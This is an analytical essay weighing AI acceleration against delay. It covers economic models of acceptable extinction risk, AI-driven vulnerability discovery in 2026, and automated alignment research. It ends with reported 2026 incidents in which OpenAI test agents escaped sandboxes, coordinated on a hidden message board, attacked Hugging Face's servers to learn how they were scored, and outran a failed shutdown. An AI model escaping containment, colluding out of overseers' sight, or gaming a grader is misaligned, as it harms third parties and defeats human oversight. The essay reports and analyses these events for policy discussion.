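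If AI would avert a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. If AI would avert every death, the break-even point is still only 0.75 points. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, should therefore wait even if AI would avert every death, because waiting lowers the chance by a full point. If the chance is 1% and safety work progresses at the same rate, waiting lowers it by only 0.1 points and is worthwhile only if AI would avert less than about 13% of deaths.

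Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours waiting. Most people who die each year are old, so averting their deaths may add fewer years than the 40 that a catastrophe would take from the average person. If each averted death adds ten years, the break-even point falls to a quarter of what it was. A cure for ageing would cancel this effect. The people it saved could live for centuries, but a catastrophe would take those centuries from everyone else, so the break-even point would return to about 0.75 points.

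Giving weight to future generations lowers the break-even point further, because a catastrophe would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would hardly affect them. The table gives the smallest cut in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, that would justify a year's delay.

| What counts | AI averts 10% of deaths | AI averts all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Living people, each life equally | 0.075 | 0.75 |
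| Living people, by years of life, with ten years gained per averted death | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| Living people plus ten future people for each of them | 0.007 | 0.07 |

Ten future people per living person is a modest assumption. Bostrom's lower estimate implies more than ten trillion per living person, so giving each future person a billionth of the weight of a living one would still divide the break-even point by more than 10,000.

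This calculation leaves out wealth, any danger in waiting itself, and rivals who might not wait.

### How much risk wealth can justify

Weighing wealth against lives requires putting a monetary value on life. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derived this value from studies of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. These studies value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

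In his first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should go on using AI until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c, u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. Since v is now about 6, society should use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so society should never start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

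How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit however rich people become, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

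In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of catastrophe, at the moment it adopts AI. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total expected well-being without AI and U₁ is total expected well-being if adoption succeeds. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

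| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the higher curvatures, even infinite wealth justifies taking only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer the way extra money does. The strongest case for accepting risk therefore rests on medicine, but most of the evidence on AI's economic effects concerns output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a separate model, also finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when curvature is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

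Jones's 29% figure comes from comparing using AI with never using it, so it doesn't settle whether to wait a year. His equations imply that, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold is about 0.7 points, close to the result of the simple calculation above. Someone could therefore accept a 29% risk when the only alternative is to give up AI for good, and still be right to wait a year to reduce it to 28%. Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) added such pauses to the model, and after he corrected an error in the code in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

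The same distinction explains why Jones and Bostrom draw opposite conclusions from concern for future generations. Jones finds that when AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because in his model every later generation lives shorter lives if society refuses AI. In Bostrom's model, a society that waits still gets the technology, so his concern for the future led him to put safety first.

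### Whether speed itself can lower the risk

In Jones's models, a world without advanced AI has no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world where nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already create a risk of catastrophe every year, so staying at the same level of technology means living with that risk indefinitely.

They call the chance of catastrophe per year the hazard rate, δ, and let it depend on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of long-term survival is e^(−X). Because society passes through each level of technology once, one can also add up the risk level by level:

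X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Moving twice as fast through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent there, and therefore the risk. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain in the end, unless the hazard rate is zero.

In this model, faster development improves humanity's chance of survival only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could make it safe, because a society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Actual consumption is C = A·x, where A is potential consumption and x is the share people keep, and the hazard rate is δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β. A poor society keeps everything, so the danger grows as technology advances. As the society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so it spends more on safety and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and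 fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for inequality. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1. γ measures the curvature that makes rich societies willing to pay for safety, which is also what makes people reluctant to gamble their lives for money.

The benefit of speed is small in their own worked example. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today and a 65% chance of long-term survival, moving ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or about 0.07 points for each year gained. If speed adds even a tenth of a point to the risk from AI for each year gained, it does more harm than good.

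Faster development could add to the danger if creating a technology is risky, and not merely having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress and ζ measures how sharply danger rises with it. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Good policy makes speed safer in their model, partly because they assume that one safety measure can protect against several risky experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works this way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

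Pethokoukis overlooks this distinction in *Faster, Please!* when he argues that taking ten steps towards safe AI in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to risk. He is right if the danger comes from the years between steps. If each step carries its own risk, ten steps are just as dangerous in five years as in twenty, or more dangerous if developers have less time to test each one. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the model, one reader asked what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. The model implied that danger would build up steadily, but the reader expected it to drop to near zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous things. Nuclear war fits the model's picture, but loss of control over AI fits the reader's better, since it would most likely begin with a new and more capable system.

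Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also applies to technology as a whole, but it can reverse if AI companies speed up frontier development while safety research keeps its old pace. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They also warn that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, a position they say readers might attribute to Andreessen. In their model, growth is safe largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

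Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version of their paper that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanently halting technological progress, but it doesn't show whether AI companies are now moving faster or slower than the safest speed.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concludes that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk the world faces from everything else that year. If those other risks total 0.1% a year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait whenever a year's safety work removes more than about 0.1 percentage points of AI risk. This threshold is far below the 0.75 points for someone who counts only living people and expects AI to end death, but it is above the zero that Bostrom's 2003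 argument might suggest. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept more risk.

### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also be useful because it gives people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied technologies with both large benefits and large costs. According to Jones's summary, they showed that society may do best to delay adoption if the costs are partly irreversible. In that case, it can be better to adopt a more transformative technology more slowly, even though its potential benefits are larger.

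A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that adopting a technology now would add 1% to this year's output, that there is a 10% chance it will prove harmful, and that a year of trials would reveal whether it is. If society adopts it now and it proves harmful, people can undo only two thirds of the damage. Adopting now pays if

B > p × λ × D,

where B is this year's gain, p the chance of harm, λ the share of damage that nobody can undo, and D the total damage. If D is 20% of a year's output, the expected irreversible loss is about 0.7% and society should adopt now. If the technology is more powerful and D is 60%, the loss is 2% and society should wait. A more powerful technology also brings larger benefits, but if it keeps improving during the trials, most of those benefits come later and waiting a year does not forfeit them.

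This reasoning gives little support to a general slowdown. A shop that uses AI to write advertisements can switch it off tomorrow, so λ is close to zero and there is no reason to wait. An electricity company that dismisses its engineers and lets AI run the grid would find it much harder to go back. The argument favours fast deployment where mistakes are easy to reverse and slow deployment elsewhere. It also implies that a delay has no value if nobody learns anything from it.

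Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to a question he left open in 2003, which is when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if only people now alive count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

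As in Jones's second model, the result changes when waiting becomes possible. Bostrom assumes that the initial risk p₀ shrinks at a steady rate r as safety work advances. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. Long delays pay only when the risk is high and safety improves at a middling pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, the work is soon done.

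Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years that the average person has left. But this implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, in old age, but the model applies the same death rate from the first year. It therefore predicts that 22% of the population would die during a ten-year wait, compared with about 7% at the current death rate. Correcting this overestimate of deaths during short delays changes the model's answer considerably.

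| Risk today | Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 5 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The longer delays in the last column are slightly too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, someone who cares only about living people should wait for years in many of the cases where Bostrom's version recommends launching at once or within months.

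Other changes to the model can lengthen or shorten the best delay. Valuing later years less, at a discount rate of 3% a year, lengthens Bostrom's eight-month delay to about two years and eight months. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while aversion to gambling with one's life favours a later one.

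Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest during the pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. This is close to the opposite of pacing, and it works only if developers can contain a finished system and are willing to hold it back. Bostrom recognises that a pause could go wrong in many ways, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or by becoming a permanent ban.

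He also argues that faster medical progress could justify a slower launch. If treatments developed without superintelligence soon slowed age-related decline by 90%, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for a safer system than die in ten years now. So using existing AI widely in medicine, as accelerationists want, could weaken the case for rushing to build more capable systems.

Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and in a preface he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Readers on LessWrong objected that the paper treats human extinction as acceptable so long as living people do well on average, although many of those people want their children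 to have happy lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but that governments come closer to doing so than to counting all possible future people equally. That describes governments' behavior without justifying it. Others pointed out that the model leaves out the possibility that a badly aligned AI, or one that served only a few powerful people, could leave many people worse off than dead.

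### Which inputs anyone has measured

Statisticians measure deaths and life expectancy well. Economists have estimated the value of a year of life and the curvature of utility, γ, from people's choices about risk, saving and work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that estimates of γ up to 2 are standard. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers Jones's acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in income, and nobody has observed how much people value life after their consumption rises 55-fold.

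The benefits of AI are harder to estimate. Measured productivity gains come from existing models and are far smaller than the 10% annual growth that Jones assumes. Nobody has measured what fraction of deaths advanced AI would avert, and no trial data support the hope of a cure for ageing. How much future people should count is a moral question that measurement can't settle.

The least certain inputs are the chance of catastrophe, how fast a year of delay would reduce it, and how sharply danger rises with speed. Jones made up his risk figures, and Bostrom tries values from 1% to 99%. In Jones's first model, doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the result from 40 years of AI to none. An accelerationist who puts the total risk at 0.1% and a critic who puts it at 10% could accept every equation here and still disagree about whether to wait.

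Each year 60 million people die, about 0.75% of the world's population. If only deaths among living people count, then even if AI would end death altogether, a year's delay would be expected to lose more lives than it saves only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.75 percentage points. An accelerationist can argue that the risk is already below 0.75%, or that safety work achieves little until developers have built the more capable systems. Neither claim follows from the number of people who die each year.

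## Using AI to defend against AI's dangers

Accelerationists believe that using AI does more to reduce its dangers than waiting does. A criminal can use a model to search a bank's software for weaknesses, but the bank can do the same, and it has more money and knows its own systems. If defenders have AI at least as good as their attackers', wider deployment could make society safer even as attacks become more sophisticated.

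Using AI for defence works only under certain conditions. Defenders must get powerful models before attackers do and install the resulting fixes quickly. The field must also be one where attacks become harder when both sides improve equally. And the danger must come from people who misuse AI. A head start helps defenders little if the threat is their own AI acting against their intentions, as it was when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

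Software security offers the best test, because both sides already use AI there and researchers keep public records of flaws, fixes and attacks.

### A record year for software flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Researchers who find one usually report it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a correction called a patch. The flaw then goes into a public register under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and users install the patch.

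*100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which used to fix about 100 flaws a month, fixed nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October. Microsoft credits language models for the number of discoveries. Attackers had begun exploiting only one of October's flaws before the patches came out.

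Defenders had a head start partly because of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April. The project gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. A few weeks later, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for defenders in October and set up three tiers of access. So the clearest example of AI helping defenders involves a company deciding who may use a model and when. A developer that releases an equally capable model to everyone on the same day gives defenders no such head start, and nobody can set up tiers of access for an open-weight model.

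Attackers have exploited only a small share of the new flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports that they exploited 1.4% in the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share was still about 1.4% in mid-November. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

But if the number of published flaws doubles and the share exploited stays steady, attackers are still exploiting more flaws. Google's threat researchers, who count more narrowly, found that attackers had exploited 141 flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The annual rate therefore rose by about two thirds. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports, using figures from Cisco's security researchers, that additions to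 the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% from a year earlier, while published flaws rose by 105%.

The low percentage is also weak evidence that AI has made anyone safer. Many of the new entries may be small mistakes in old code that no attacker would have bothered with, and attackers have had little time to exploit a flaw published in October. Better evidence would be the number of attacks that failed because someone had installed a patch in time, but nobody can count those.

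### Patches as instructions for attackers

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old version of a program with the new one, then attack anyone who has not updated. Google's researchers think hackers may find AI more useful for this than for discovering new flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more had joined within seven days.

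Attackers are getting faster at exploiting published flaws, while defenders are getting slower at patching them. Among flaws that attackers exploit, the median time from publication to first attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, KIberblick reports. The median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable (2026), which summarises Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The median patch time is still shorter than the median time to attack, but the damage happens in cases far from the median, such as when a company that takes six months to patch has a flaw that hackers exploit in four days. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks that use a published working demonstration begin within 48 hours of its publication.

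Companies are slow to install updates partly because they often have to test them first in case they break other software, and 1,400 updates in one month make that harder. In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told federal agencies to rank flaws by how exposed and how attractive to attackers they are, and to fix the worst within three days. More companies could do the same without a better AI model.

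AI helps defenders most before a software flaw becomes public and attackers most afterwards. Whether it favours defence overall depends on how long systems stay unpatched after disclosure, which is mostly determined by staffing, testing and automatic updates.

### When finding outruns fixing

Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program receive F reports of flaws a month and can fix R of them. If they start with no backlog, they have (F − R) × t flaws left to fix after t months.

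| | Reports a month | Fixes a month | Unfixed after a year | Wait for the next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 10 | 24 | 2.4 months |
| AI doubles the reports | 24 | 10 | 168 | 17 months |
| AI doubles reports and fixes | 24 | 20 | 48 | 2.4 months |

Doubling the number of reports makes the backlog seven times as large, because the volunteers were already working at capacity. They can fix 120 of the year's 288 flaws. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would use only about four, so the backlog would be manageable if the volunteers knew which flaws were dangerous. But AI is not yet good at identifying those. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

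Project Glasswing has the same problem on a larger scale. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic had found almost 12,000 more possible flaws since September but marked only 15 more as fixed.

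These figures make the project look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) lists 629 patches on its dashboard, where it counts every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. That count was 421 in September, so maintainers released about 200 patches in the period for which VulnCheck found 15. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique with an advertisement.

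Even the more generous count shows a growing backlog. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recorded 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws in June. By November, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087. The share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Some of those reports will never need a patch. Anthropic sent more than 3,200 of them without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that countless other products use to transfer data, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. His results are consistent with outside security firms having confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, since a mistake in the code can be real without being useful to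 an attacker. But someone has to tell the difference, and Anthropic says that human review limits the pace. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had produced.

An unreported flaw becomes more dangerous after Anthropic finds it only if somebody else finds it too. Others do find some of the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also treats more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign of rediscovery, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of them repeated the company's own earlier findings.

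AI could shrink the backlog if it wrote the patches as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models rarely repaired a flaw completely while keeping the rest of the program working as before. They often closed one route of attack but left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so AI may already do better. For now, it would be reckless to let a model patch important software without a skilled engineer checking the result.

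The best argument for the accelerationists is that old code will run out of flaws. Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through that code. If developers also have AI check new code before they release it, attackers could be left with very little to find, which would give defenders a lasting advantage. The rise in CVE numbers would then be a temporary effect of the clean-up. But programmers now use AI to write new code much faster, and plenty of old routers and other devices will never get an update. Even if the optimists are right about the long run, finding flaws faster lengthens the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed in the meantime, and money for maintainers would shorten it.

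### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a finished patch to a billion computers overnight, but a vaccine takes much longer to reach people. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and two days later the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine. People outside clinical trials first received it that December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took the rest, and most people in poor countries were still waiting a year later.

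An attacker faces physical obstacles too, since growing and releasing a dangerous virus takes skill and equipment. But once released, a contagious virus spreads by itself, while protection has to be distributed. If AI made both sides equally good at design, the attacker would gain more, because design is a larger part of the attacker's work than of the defender's.

Some defences work against diseases nobody has seen yet. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill many kinds of germs, and monitoring sewage can reveal an outbreak early. Builders need years to fit filters and lamps in schools, hospitals and offices, so these help only if the work begins long before an attack. In Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis argues that rich, technologically advanced countries don't need perfect foresight, because they can commit their resources to problems as they happen. That is a good answer to a danger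 that grows slowly, but a country that starts buying air filters in the first week of a pandemic will receive most of them after it ends.

### Handing the safety research to AI

Patches and filters protect people from misuse. Accelerationists hope that AI will also do much of the alignment research needed to deal with AI that acts against human intentions. If it can, the faster progress that brings this danger would also help solve it.

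The best evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents worked on ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, trained the models further, and tried to improve the models' scores on several safety tests at once without making them much less capable.

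The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and on deception the best one also beat ideas from experienced researchers. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained for, to audits that used longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that the agents had not just taught the models to pass particular tests. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

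This is impressive, but the agents could see a score and keep trying until it improved. The failures that most worry safety researchers may have no such score. For example, a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested would score well on the measurements the agents were trying to improve. Before any results exist, someone has to decide which research might detect that behaviour.

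AI models are much worse at this kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing would score 50% on average, and with so few pairs it would reach 60% about one time in thirty.

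The test has its own limits, since experts can be wrong. Anthropic explains that, for lack of a better standard, the researchers looked for cases on which people agree. The models have therefore failed on comparatively clear cases, and nobody has tested them on contested ones.

Chen and colleagues used existing models, so their result is a reason to give safety researchers more of today's AI, but little reason to hurry the next generation. Better models would presumably do better safety research, but they would also speed up the development of their successors, and AI already does a growing share of that work. Safety research would advance relative to capabilities research only if it received a larger share of the added effort than it has of the current effort. Progress on capabilities is also easier to measure than progress on safety, so AI systems that do their best research when results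 are easy to score may widen the gap unless companies deliberately direct them to safety.

### Speeding up only the defences

Vitalik Buterin built a version of accelerationism around this kind of choice. In late 2023 he published a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls his position "d/acc". The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", which means advancing some technologies ahead of others. He discussed the position at length with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

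Buterin shares Andreessen's view that technology has made life far better, but disagrees that the market will develop technologies in a good order, because the pursuit of profit does not reliably favour those that protect people. He would put money and talent into secure software, protection against pandemics and better ways to check information. He also wants defences that don't depend on a powerful authority, since a government or company strong enough to protect everyone could also control them. Glasswing is an awkward success by that standard, because one company decides who may use its best model for defence.

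Critics can object that many technologies cannot be sorted into defensive and offensive, since a model that finds software flaws for a maintainer also finds them for a thief. This is a serious problem for speeding up "defensive AI" as a category. It matters less in the later stages of defence, where defence now falls behind, because a tested patch, an automatic update or an air filter is of almost no use to an attacker. E/acc's founders would also object that no planner can foresee which technologies a society will need. That objection has less force here too, because a government doesn't need to predict the next pandemic to know that hospitals should have clean air.

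The record of 2026 supports Buterin's selective speed much better than speed in general. Defenders did well where Anthropic gave them early access and where companies such as Microsoft had the staff to turn discoveries into patches. KIberblick runs a small AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports, though it, too, has a service to promote. General speed would make people safer only if improvements that reach attackers and defenders at once helped defenders more, but so far the number of exploited flaws has gone up.

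Selective speed does not settle how fast frontier development should go. Defences that take years to install must be in place before the capability they guard against arrives, so a government can either start earlier or delay the capability. Where it can start now, as with air filters and automatic updates, it does not need to slow development. But no defence is ready to install against alignment failures that nobody yet knows how to measure, and more money can't guarantee that researchers will find one in time.

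## Learning from use, and the failures of 2026

Accelerationists argue that some faults appear only in use, because developers can't foresee what millions of people will do with a model. They say a company that releases small improvements often can repair each fault while its systems are still fairly weak. Schools, courts and employers can also adjust to a series of small changes instead of a single large one.

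OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, based its early release policy on this idea. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, while it watched for misuse. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a gradual transition to powerful AI would be better than a sudden one, and that the company should deploy its models, learn quickly and adjust. He said it would change this plan significantly if the harm from releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

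### The overhang argument

Holding models back may even add to the danger, because progress continues out of public view. If a company's models improve by one step every six months, releasing each one means the public deals with one step at a time, while training for two years without a release means it faces four at once. AI researchers call such a jump an overhang. Bostrom advises finishing a powerful system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, which would create an overhang on purpose.

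This is a good argument against training at full speed in secret, but not against pacing. A company that takes a year over each step instead of six months has fewer improvements to release, and each release is still one step.

Altman's essay also makes a version of this argument about compute. If developers stopped training while factories kept making chips, the first company to resume could train a far larger model than anyone had tried before. If the compute available for training doubles every six months, a company that used all of it after a year's halt would train its next model with four times the compute of its last one. Without the halt, it would have reached the same level in two smaller steps, with a chance to study the model in between. The danger is real, but a company can avoid it by raising its compute in stages after a halt, provided that competitors or investors don't push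 it to catch up at once.

### When failure teaches

Learning from failure works when people notice the error, when the damage stays small and when they can undo most of it. They must also finish the repair before a much more capable system arrives. If *d* is the time it takes to notice a fault, *r* the time it takes to repair it and *T* the time until the next jump in capability, developers keep up only if

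d + r < T.

Otherwise the next system may have the same fault and more power to do damage with it.

Many faults in chatbots meet these conditions. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers couldn't find the cases, nobody died or lost a home, and the court disregarded the brief. Faults in the hospital software for predicting sepsis were harder to learn from, because doctors using it could not see which patients it had missed.

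The incidents of 2026 are a harder test, because the faults were in AI agents that could act for days without supervision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, isolated computers that should keep an agent from reaching the internet or other agents. On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of the store in early July did not know that agents were using it as a message board. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. This account comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

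On 8 July agents set up a new board. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for clues to how the test was scored. They had already found a way to produce the hidden codes, but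 their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained limited private data and got the credentials for the company's messaging system. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

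Activity against Hugging Face began to fall on 12 July, a week before OpenAI learned of the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to many agents, including the main coordinators, reaching the end of their allotted runs, and to the agents finding nothing useful about the scoring. So OpenAI's safeguards did not limit the damage in this case.

OpenAI then isolated its test computers more strictly. It also extended a system that monitors agents' written reasoning to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes of an alarm. The company also began training models to stop when a task is impossible. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had monitored many of its training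 runs before July, but not these tests, so part of what it learned from the incident was to use a precaution it already had, which it could have done without an attack.

Two months later, on 20 September, another agent escaped. Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that a model working on an information-search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice an escape from days to minutes, but had not yet built a reliable way to stop one.

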